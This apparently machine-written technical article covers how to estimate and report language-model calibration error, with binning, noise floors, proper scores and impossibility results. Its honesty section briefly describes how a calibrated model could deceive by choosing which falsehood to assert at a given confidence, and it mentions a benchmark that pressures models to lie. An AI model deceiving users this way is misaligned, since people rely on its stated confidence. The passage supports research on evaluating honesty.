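# Measuring whether language models know what they know: calibration estimates, their errors, and how to report them

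## What it means to say that a model knows what it knows

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. A language model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. For example, four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Weather forecasters have checked their rain probabilities this way for decades, and *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces the reliability diagram, the usual plot for this check, to Murphy and Winkler in 1977. Machine-learning researchers took a strong interest in calibration after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that large neural networks were more accurate than their predecessors but much worse calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident.

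The phrase "know what they know" comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. They reasoned that a model must have some knowledge of its own knowledge if it gives calibrated replies when asked whether it can answer a given question. People now usually support such claims with a reliability diagram and the expected calibration error (ECE), a single number computed from the same data. Often nobody measures calibration at all. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

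### The calibration curve

Write C for the confidence attached to an answer and Y for the outcome, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Perfect calibration then means

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid C = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

The left-hand side, taken as a function of p, is the calibration curve: the true accuracy at each level of confidence. For a calibrated model the curve is the diagonal. Where the curve runs below the diagonal the model is overconfident, and where it runs above, underconfident. The average distance between confidence and curve is the true calibration error:

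$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\Pr(Y = 1 \mid C) - C\bigr|.$$

An evaluator can't observe the curve or this error directly, because the probabilities refer to the whole population of questions the model might face, and the evaluator has only a few hundred or a few thousand of them. A single answer is nearly useless for estimating either one. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that an answer with confidence 0.7 misses by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong, however good the model is. The evaluator therefore has to pool answers with equal or similar confidences and compare their accuracy as a group with their confidence.

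### From answers to a diagram and a number

Suppose a model gives each answer one of five confidence levels, and an evaluator grades 100 answers at each level.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 51 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 68 | 0.68 | +0.03 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 88 | 0.88 | +0.03 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 91 | 0.91 | −0.04 |

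The evaluator draws a reliability diagram by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, computing the mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and plotting accuracy against mean confidence, with the diagonal for comparison. Lane advises placing each marker at the bin's mean confidence rather than its centre, which misleads when the answers bunch at one end of the bin. The diagram estimates the calibration curve from a finite sample, which is easy to forget once a line joins the points.

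The binned ECE condenses the diagram to the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|a_b - c_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $n$ the total, $a_b$ the accuracy in the bin and $c_b$ its mean confidence. With five bins of equal size, the model above scores (0.04 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives "estimated" as the preferred reading of the E, because the number comes from a sample. That name is better but is not widely used. The estimate is also systematically biased.

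Evaluators form bins in two common ways. Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of confidence; Guo and colleagues divided the interval from 0 to 1 into M bins of width 1/M. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of answers; Kadavath and colleagues used ten of these. The choice matters because language models' confidences tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small open models for a confidence between 0 and 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Equal-width bins would put those seven-eighths of the answers at the right-hand edge of the plot and spread the remaining eighth across the other points, which would look just as reliable. Equal-mass bins base every point on the same number of answers, but where answers are sparse, a bin may cover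 a wide range of confidences and its average may hide real differences within that range.

The number of bins matters too. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and gets three drastically different diagrams. The five-level model shows how this happens. Ten equal-width bins keep its levels apart, but five merge 0.65 with 0.75 and 0.85 with 0.95. Gaps of opposite sign then cancel inside a bin, and the ECE of the same 500 answers drops from 3.8 points to 1.4.

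A calibration chart and the calibration error reported in the same paper may measure different things. Kadavath and colleagues drew their charts from the probabilities of all the options in a multiple-choice question, but computed expected calibration error (ECE) from only the most likely option. They define both explicitly.

Dimitriadis and colleagues note that binning is straightforward when a forecaster uses only a few distinct probabilities. The five-level model does this, and any binning scheme that keeps its levels separate gives the same five points, so disagreements about the results can't be due to the binning.

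### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers extract at least four kinds of confidence signal from language models, and a calibration claim is about a model together with one of these signals.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so token probabilities are always produced as part of generating an answer. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole string. Longer strings get smaller products, so evaluators often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens. The result measures confidence in a particular wording rather than in the claim it expresses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which make the same claim but split the probability between them.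 Kadavath and colleagues addressed this in two ways. They gave multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. For open questions, they showed the model an answer it had proposed and used the probability it gave to that answer being true.

The stated percentage is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to do this for arithmetic, and observed that the method works for any system that outputs language, even if its probabilities are inaccessible. The stated percentage is also the only one of the four numbers that an ordinary user sees.

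To measure agreement among samples, the evaluator asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and checks how much the answers agree in meaning. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers per question, which gives a coarse score that is often near its minimum or maximum.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. Kadavath and colleagues trained something similar, an added output that estimates the probability that the model knows the answer before it gives one. They pointed out that this output may have learned how hard a question is for anybody rather than whether this model knows the answer, a problem that applies to probes generally.

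The four signals can disagree on the same question, and experiments that compare them find that they often do.

### Calibrated and uninformative

A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with a true calibration error of zero. But its confidence does not help a user decide which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. The model has no discrimination, which is the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

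The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(C_i - Y_i)^2$$

In 1973 Murphy showed how to split it into three parts. With $a$ for the overall accuracy and the other symbols as before,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(c_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(a_b - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

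The calibration term is like ECE, but it averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of the absolute gaps. Resolution measures how much each bin's accuracy differs from the overall accuracy, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

The always-70% model scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Suppose another model is also right 70% of the time, but assigns 90% confidence to half its answers and 50% to the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Its calibration term is also zero, but its resolution is 0.04, so its Brier score falls to 0.17. ECE is zero for both models, although a user would clearly prefer the second, which separates its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. For the five-level model, the sum is 0.0015 − 0.0213 + 0.1943 = 0.1745. Removing all measured miscalibration would improve that score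 by less than 1%, so the Brier score is poorly suited to settling disputes about a few points of calibration.

Murphy's split is exact when the confidences take a few distinct values. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that with continuous confidences, it holds exactly for a modified predictor in which each confidence is replaced by the mean of its bin. Without bins, the split degenerates if every answer has a different confidence. The accuracy at each confidence is then 0 or 1, so the calibration term equals the whole Brier score and the resolution is at its maximum, whatever the model.

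AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a purer measure of discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The always-70% model gets 0.5, which is chance, and the five-level model gets 0.71. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves it unchanged. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses this property to interpret its finding that the confidence four models stated had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60. Such rescaling can make stated confidence match accuracy on average, but it cannot improve how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

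Ghosh and colleagues found this difference in real data when they compared signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but sample agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the 28% base rate, like a forecaster who announces the climate average every day. These models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently, but a model of any size can get a low ECE by keeping its stated confidence near its base rate.

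Brier scores are also sometimes mistaken for a measure of calibration alone. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions with the Brier score and presents the result as a ranking of calibration, in which the most accurate model does not come first. That ranking may well be right, but a model can rise in a Brier ranking through better resolution, or just by answering more questions correctly, even if its calibration is unchanged.

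### Calibration and honesty

A person who says "I'm 90% sure" is making a claim about themselves as well as about the world, and the listener relies on it. For this reason, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) treats calibration as part of the most basic level of honesty and says that an assistant should be correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It adds that imitating a humble expert's answers would not be enough.

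Calibration is different from honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes, a truthful system as one that asserts only what is true, and an undeluded system as one that believes only what is true. Honesty therefore depends on whether a statement matches a belief, while calibration compares a set of statements with the facts, regardless of what the model believes. To measure honesty, an evaluator needs a separate way to find out what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) elicits the belief with one prompt and the statement with another that pressures the model to lie, then checks whether they match.

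So a calibrated model can deceive. *Truthful AI* describes how a model could do this by assigning 90% confidence to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one. Its accuracy at that level would be exactly 90%, and it would have chosen which falsehood to tell. In the table above, nine answers at the 0.95 level were wrong, and the diagram would look the same if one of them were a lie. A model could also copy the confidence of a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Lin, Hilton and Evans raised this possibility but thought it unlikely for GPT-3, since its calibration carried over to varied arithmetic questions and its strengths in arithmetic are unlike a human's.

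A sincere model can also be miscalibrated. If it internally estimates a 95% chance of being right, reports 95%, and is right 80% of the time, it has misjudged its own ability but has not lied. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes dishonesty (stating what the system assesses as false) from incompetence (stating a falsehood it assesses as true) for plain statements. It acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

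Whether a model's stated confidence reports any inner estimate is an open question. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) takes the sceptical view that worded uncertainty reflects what text is likely in the context, so a model could be "certain" that its reply should contain the words "I'm not sure". Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, provide some support for this view. In three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they could read the likely accuracy of an answer from one direction in the internal activity and the stated confidence from another, and the two directions were almost perpendicular. They conclude that the models know when they are likely to be wrong but fail to express it. That conclusion goes a little far, because a model may not use all the information that a probe can extract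 from it. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that stated confidence helped to predict when four models would decline to answer, even after allowing for a separate, better-calibrated measure of their confidence. Stated confidence therefore seems to be at least loosely connected to something inside the model.

### One plot, two readings

The five-level model's diagram supports two correct readings. The first is that the model stays close to the diagonal: no point is more than 5 percentage points off, the ECE is 3.8, and the gaps alternate in sign with no apparent pattern. The second is that the model is overconfident at the right-hand end, where a user is most likely to act without checking. At 95% confidence it should make 5 errors in 100, but it made 9, nearly double the rate its stated confidence implies.

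Suppose a different model produces the same five accuracies from 1,000 answers at each level instead of 100. Its reliability diagram, ECE, Brier score and AUROC are all identical to the first model's. Guo and colleagues remark that a reliability diagram does not display how many answers lie behind each point, and here the two models differ only in that number, so the first has 4 surplus errors at the top level and the second has 40. The two readers could not settle their disagreement from either plot. They might start by asking how far the points of a perfectly calibrated model would stray from the diagonal by chance, with 100 answers behind each point and then with 1,000.

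## What mathematics proves about estimating calibration error

Even if the five-level model were perfectly calibrated, its point at 95% confidence would typically fall about 2 percentage points from the diagonal when based on 100 answers, and its point at 55% about 5. With 1,000 answers, the figures are 0.7 and 1.6. ECE adds up the sizes of these deviations and ignores their signs, so chance alone produces a positive score. Opposite gaps inside a bin cancel, which lowers the score. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that any estimate of calibration error has to account for both effects.

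### The noise floor

Suppose a calibrated model gives answer i the confidence $C_i$. The answer is right with probability $C_i$, so the difference $Y_i - C_i$ averages zero and has variance $C_i(1-C_i)$. A bin's gap between accuracy and mean confidence is the average of these differences over its $n_b$ answers. The gap therefore has mean zero and variance $v_b/n_b$, where $v_b$ is the bin's average of $C(1-C)$. Unless the bin is very small, the gap is roughly normal, and the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, of its standard deviation. Weighting the bins as ECE does gives the noise floor, the binned ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would score by chance:

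$$\text{noise floor} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\sqrt{\frac{v_b}{n_b}}$$

For the five-level model, $v_b$ falls from 0.2475 at 55% confidence to 0.0475 at 95%. With 100 answers per level, the expected chance gaps are 4.0, 3.8, 3.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points, which average 3.2. The ECEs of calibrated models would therefore vary around 3.2 with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so this model's ECE of 3.8 on 500 answers is well within what chance would produce. On 5,000 answers, the expected ECE of a calibrated model drops to 1.0 and the standard deviation to 0.35, so an ECE of 3.8 would be far outside what chance would produce, even if the reliability diagram were identical.

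The floor also depends on the bins. It is 2.5 for the five equal-width bins that cut the model's ECE to 1.4, so switching to those bins moved the score from slightly above the floor to below it.

Using more bins raises the floor, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of bins. On 500 answers, a calibrated model with a similar range of confidences, all slightly different, would score about 10 points with 50 bins and 33 points with one answer per bin. More data does not help if the number of bins grows in proportion. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a version of ECE that weights bins by width. If every bin holds ten answers, the mean squared gap of a calibrated model tends to 1/60 as the number of answers grows, a typical gap of 13 points.

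For a model that may be miscalibrated, Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, give the general formula. If a bin's true gap has size g and its noise has standard deviation s, the expected size of the measured gap is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,s\,e^{-g^2/2s^2} + g\,\bigl[1 - 2\Phi(-g/s)\bigr],$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting g to zero recovers the noise floor's term for that bin. With s at 4 points, a true gap of zero measures 3.2 on average, a true gap of 4 measures 4.7, and a true gap of 10 measures 10.0. Noise therefore inflates the scores of well-calibrated models most and hardly touches those of bad ones. It also follows that subtracting the whole floor from a score corrects too much, unless the model really is calibrated.

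The normal approximation is poor for small bins near 100% confidence, where language models' confidences tend to cluster. For ten answers at 99% confidence, it gives an average gap of 2.5 points from chance alone, while the exact binomial calculation gives 1.8. An evaluator can avoid the approximation by keeping the model's confidences, repeatedly simulating right and wrong answers at exactly those rates, and averaging the resulting ECEs.

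### Cancellation inside a bin

The downward error would remain with unlimited data. Write r(p) for the height of the calibration curve above the diagonal at confidence p. The true calibration error averages |r|, while binned ECE first averages r within each bin and then takes the absolute value. The absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values, so

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[r(C) \mid \text{bin}]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|r(C)| \mid \text{bin}\,\bigr].$$

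In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) use this inequality to prove that binned error is never larger than true error when both are measured over the whole population. They also construct, for any set of bins, a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

If half of a model's answers have confidence 0.49 and are always wrong, and the other half have confidence 0.51 and are always right, the true calibration error is 0.49. But if one bin holds all the answers, its accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.5, so the gap between them is zero.

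Kumar and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real image classifier, a VGG16 network with 64% accuracy on ImageNet. They recalibrated it, then measured its binned error on 25,000 images with different numbers of equal-mass bins. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, and at least twice that with finer bins. Part of such a rise can be noise, so it is evidence of hidden miscalibration only if it exceeds the rise in the noise floor. If $v_b$ is around 0.15, moving from 15 bins to 100 with 25,000 images raises the noise floor from 0.008 to 0.020.

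Using more bins reduces cancellation but increases noise, so an intermediate number should be best. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds on the combined bias for equal-width and equal-mass bins, and used them to find an optimal number of bins. If the curve's slope is limited, cancellation can hide an error proportional to the bin width, which is 1/B for B equal-width bins. With n answers, noise contributes an error proportional to $\sqrt{B/n}$. The two errors roughly balance when B is about the cube root of n, which is 8 bins for 500 answers and 17 for 5,000. This calculation leaves out constants that depend on the shape of the curve, which the evaluator does not know.

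### What no estimator can do

Some estimators are better than binning, but none can be accurate for every possible calibration curve.

A badly miscalibrated model can look calibrated in a test of 5,000 answers. Suppose a model never states exactly the same confidence twice, and divide the confidence scale into a billion intervals. Each interval is independently assigned to have all its answers right, with probability equal to the confidence there, or else all wrong. The model is badly miscalibrated because its accuracy at any exact confidence is 0 or 1. But the 5,000 answers will almost certainly all fall in different intervals, so each will appear to be right independently with probability equal to its stated confidence, as it would be for a calibrated model.

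Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove a general limit in *T-Cal*. Suppose an evaluator assumes only that the calibration curve is continuous, and uses a test that wrongly rejects calibrated models at most 5% of the time. For any sample size, there is a model with a true calibration error of at least 0.1 that the test will miss at least 95% of the time. On that model, the test does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting 5% of models at random.

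Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a matching limit for estimation, which they adapt from earlier work. They measure calibration error as the average squared distance between confidence and curve. If the model can produce every confidence in some interval around c, then for any estimator $\hat{E}_n$ there are populations of questions for which its expected value is wrong by c(1 − c)/2 or arbitrarily close to it:

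$$\sup_P \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{E}_n] - \text{squared error}\,\bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{c(1-c)}{2}.$$

The bound follows from comparing the sliver model with a calibrated one. Near confidence c, the sliver model's squared calibration error is c(1 − c), and the calibrated model's is zero. The estimator receives the same kind of data from both, so its average estimate is the same for both and must be wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2 for one of them. This bound is 0.125 at c = 0.5 and 0.024 at c = 0.95, regardless of sample size.

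These are worst-case results, and people sometimes overstate them. In the proof by Lee and colleagues, the curve that defeats an estimator changes with the sample size, because more data resolves the old slivers and the adversary needs finer ones. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) describes the finding as if a single continuous curve could defeat every estimator even with infinite data. But Chatterjee and Barber prove that their estimator, rankECE, converges to the true squared error for any one fixed model. Without assumptions, an evaluator still cannot have a guarantee that the estimate will be close after 5,000 answers, or after any other number chosen in advance.

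### Assumptions that rescue estimation

The impossibility results are easiest to avoid with a model that has few distinct confidences, such as the five-level one. If each value has its own bin, the only error left in the estimate is sampling noise. The results therefore don't apply to percentages stated in whole numbers, which take at most 101 values, or to the share of ten samples that agree, which takes at most eleven. They do apply to token probabilities and to most probes. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves a kind of converse, that any training or recalibration procedure that guarantees low true calibration error on every population must usually produce a model whose confidences almost all come from a limited set of values. In practice, even stated percentages can be hard to assess, because the model may give a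 rarely used value for only three or four answers.

For continuous confidences, the most useful assumption is that the curve never falls as confidence rises. Ciosek and colleagues work with total variation, the sum of all the curve's rises and falls. A curve that never falls and stays between 0 and 1 has a total variation of at most 1, while the sliver model's is in the hundreds of millions. Given a limit on total variation, they compute an upper bound on the true calibration error that holds with a chosen probability at any sample size. They concede that no finite sample can verify the limit, but argue that a classifier learns to separate positive cases from negative ones, so higher scores should go with a higher chance of a positive. Chatterjee and Barber call the assumption mild for the same reason.

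Among language models' confidence signals, that argument fits probes best, because they are trained to predict correctness. It fits token probabilities less well, because they come mostly from training to predict text, with correctness as a by-product. It fits stated percentages worst, since in four models they separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, and a nearly flat curve can easily dip. But estimation does not need a strictly rising curve. A few dips add little to the total variation, and only very rapid oscillation makes estimation much harder. Such oscillation seems unlikely, since a model would have to be, for example, reliable at a confidence of 0.731 and unreliable at 0.732.

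Lee and colleagues are more concerned, arguing that their impossibility result is more relevant to modern systems because larger models can represent more complicated functions. They instead assume that the curve is Hölder smooth, meaning that its height changes by at most a constant times the change in confidence raised to the power s. The smallest error a test can then reliably detect shrinks as $n^{-2s/(4s+1)}$. With s = 1, which limits the slope, halving that error takes almost six times as many answers, compared with four times in ordinary statistical problems. They think smoothness is reasonable for many neural networks, but their argument depends on a condition about the shape of the classes that they call essentially unverifiable.

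Ciosek and colleagues also show how to enforce smoothness instead of assuming it, by adding a small random amount to every confidence before using it. If the noise has width h, the new curve's slope cannot exceed 1/(2h), whatever the shape of the original curve. The certificate then covers the perturbed model, not the original, so the user has to receive the perturbed confidences. In their experiments, the noise barely reduced classification performance. Applied to the sliver model, it mixes neighbouring slivers and produces a model that is actually close to calibrated.

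### Small changes, large jumps

The two-answer example also shows a problem with the true calibration error itself, which can change sharply when confidences barely change. If the confidences of 0.49 and 0.51 both become 0.50, every answer has the same confidence, which matches the overall accuracy, and the error falls from 0.49 to zero. This happens because calibration error compares confidence with accuracy separately at each exact value, so even a tiny difference in confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones.

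Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) use such a pair in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* to show that binned ECE has the same problem. An even number of equal-width bins, such as ten, has a boundary at 0.5 that separates the two kinds of answer, which gives an ECE of nearly one half. An odd number, such as eleven, puts both kinds in the middle bin and gives the same model an ECE of zero.

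Researchers disagree about how often this matters. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) showed that, with finitely many possible inputs, the jumps occur only where a model gives two or more inputs the same confidence. A model with continuous outputs would do this only by coincidence. They also built a smoothed version of ECE that has no jumps, and it nearly matched binned ECE on standard image classifiers. They conclude that the problem may not arise in practice. The match is reassuring about the choice of bins, but both measures average over nearby confidences and would miss the same fine-grained errors. Identical confidences are also normal when a model states its confidence as a percentage, since it may give "90%" for thousands of questions.

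Błasiok and colleagues respond by changing the quantity to measure. Their distance from calibration is the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

$$\text{dCE}(f) = \inf_{g \text{ calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(X) - g(X)|$$

Here f(X) is the model's confidence on question X, and g ranges over all perfectly calibrated assignments of confidences to the same questions. The two-answer model is 0.01 from calibration, since changing both confidences to 0.50 makes it calibrated. The distance never exceeds the true calibration error, because replacing each confidence with the accuracy at that confidence always produces a calibrated model, and the average change equals the calibration error.

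The distance from calibration depends on the questions themselves, but an evaluator usually has only confidences and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues prove that such data can determine the distance only to within a square. Ignoring constants, a measured value of 0.01 could mean a distance of 0.01 or 0.1. They identify several measures that reach this limit. One is a modified form of binning that shifts all the bin boundaries by the same random amount and adds the average bin width to the score. Its guarantee requires a large addition to the score, 10 percentage points with ten equal-width bins.

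### Measures to estimate and measures to act on

Decisions based on a model's confidence can be badly wrong even when its distance from calibration is small. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, a language model answers three quarters of its questions correctly, and gives its right answers 74% confidence and its wrong ones 76%. Changing every confidence to 75% would make the model perfectly calibrated, so its distance from calibration is only 0.01. But a user who accepts answers with at least 75% confidence would accept all the wrong ones and reject all the right ones.

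A calibration measure is testable if an evaluator can estimate it reliably from finite data, and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions. True calibration error is actionable because a user who takes the confidences at face value loses at most the calibration error, compared with making the best possible use of them. It is not testable in general, for the reasons above. The distance from calibration is not actionable, but it is testable, at least in the approximate sense that Błasiok and colleagues establish.

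Their compromise is the cutoff calibration error. Choose any interval of confidences, add up the signed differences between outcome and confidence for the answers inside it, and divide by the total number of answers. The cutoff error is the largest absolute value that any interval gives:

$$\sup_{I}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - C)\,\mathbf{1}\{C \in I\}\bigr]\bigr|$$

The 74/76 model scores 0.195, so this measure detects its miscalibration. The five-level model scores 1.4 points, which is its overall overconfidence, measured on the interval that covers the whole scale. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues had earlier proposed essentially the same sample statistic, and their results show how large it should be by chance. For a calibrated model with many distinct confidences, the statistic averages about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the overall gap, or about 3 points on 500 answers if the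 confidences are like the five-level model's.

"Testable" here describes how the error shrinks as data accumulate, and the proven margins are very wide. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with 95% probability, the cutoff error estimated with n answers is within about 22/√n of the truth. With 500 answers, that margin is about 1, the largest error possible. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about five million answers. The chance level computed from Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' limit is a much better guide to the noise in ordinary samples.

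The decision guarantee is also narrower than the one for the true calibration error. It compares the user only with rules under which a higher confidence never makes acceptance less likely. Rossellini and colleagues defend this restriction by pointing out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that it ignores other kinds of miscalibration, such as systematic overconfidence. Overconfidence is a poor example, because an interval at the top of the scale does detect it there. The undetected errors are those that change sign from one narrow range of confidence to the next.

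Bairaktari and colleagues want a guarantee against all of these. They measure the harm by swap regret, which is how much a user could have gained by replacing every instance of one action with another. They first prove that a measure that bounds this regret for users who respond to the exact confidence cannot also vanish on large samples from calibrated models. If every confidence in a sample is different, the user can pick the best action for each answer separately in hindsight, so the regret on the sample is large even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

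Their solution is to have the user round each confidence to a grid before acting, so that the best actions in hindsight can no longer be chosen separately for every answer. For such users they construct a measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, which bounds full swap regret up to a constant factor. Its estimation error shrinks almost as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, and they prove that no measure of this kind can do better than $n^{-1/2}$. Twice the ordinary binned ECE gives the same kind of bound for users who round to its bins, but with about $n^{1/3}$ bins its estimation error shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$.

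| Measure | Score of the 74/76 model | Estimable without assumptions about the curve? | Who is protected by a small value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 0.385 | No | Anyone who acts on the exact confidence |
| Distance from calibration | 0.01 | Approximately | Nobody in particular |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.195 | Yes | Users who compare themselves with order-preserving rules |
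| Binned ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.005 | Yes, once the bins are fixed | Users who round to the same bins |

In the last row, binned ECE gives a dangerous model an almost perfect score. That score is adequate for a user who reads both 74% and 76% as "between 70% and 80%". This user treats all the answers alike and never makes the disastrous selection, so the errors that cancel inside the bin would not have affected their decisions. An evaluator who knows how finely people will read a model's confidence therefore has a reason to choose one bin width over another, which they could not get from the sample alone.

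## Estimators that subtract the sampling noise

Subtracting the whole noise floor from a binned ECE overcorrects when the model is miscalibrated, because noise adds less to a large absolute gap than to a small one. Squared gaps are easier to correct because noise increases them, on average, by the variance of the noise, whatever the size of the true gap. The evaluator can estimate that variance from the answers in the bin.

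### The debiased squared estimator

Meteorologists worked this out for the calibration term in Murphy's split of the Brier score, which is the average squared gap. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that the standard estimate of this term is too high. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) adds that the standard split overstates how much recalibration could improve a forecast. Kumar and colleagues later brought the meteorologists' correction to machine learning:

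$$\hat{E}^2 = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(a_b - c_b)^2 - \frac{a_b(1-a_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

For each bin, the evaluator squares the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, subtracts $a_b(1-a_b)/(n_b-1)$, and averages the results, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The table shows this calculation for the five-level model, with every entry in units of 0.0001.

| Confidence | Squared gap | Subtract (100 answers) | Result | Subtract (1,000 answers) | Result |
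|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 16.0 | 25.2 | −9.2 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.65 | 9.0 | 22.0 | −13.0 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.75 | 25.0 | 21.2 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| 0.85 | 9.0 | 10.7 | −1.7 | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.95 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| Average | 15.0 | 17.5 | −2.5 | 1.7 | 13.3 |

With 500 answers in total, the estimate is −0.00025, so it detects no miscalibration. With 5,000 answers and the same reliability diagram, the estimate is 0.0013, and its square root, the root-mean-square error, is 3.6 percentage points. Without the correction, that error is 3.9 points for both samples.

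The correction can matter even with thousands of observations. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, applied it to ten years of daily forecasts of unusually warm days in Dresden. With ten equal-width bins, the calibration term fell from 0.00091 to 0.00041, and its square root fell from 3.0 to 2.0 percentage points. More than half of the uncorrected term was therefore the expected contribution of sampling noise.

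### Why the subtraction works for squares

Let π be the true accuracy in a bin. The measured accuracy a averages π and has variance $\pi(1-\pi)/n_b$. Treating the bin's confidence c as fixed, the expected squared gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(a-c)^2 = (\pi-c)^2 + \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n_b}.$$

The last term is the noise. The evaluator does not know $\pi$ and can substitute $a$, but $a(1-a)$ averages only $(n_b-1)/n_b$ times $\pi(1-\pi)$, so the resulting estimate is slightly too small on average. Dividing by $n_b-1$ instead of $n_b$ removes this bias exactly.

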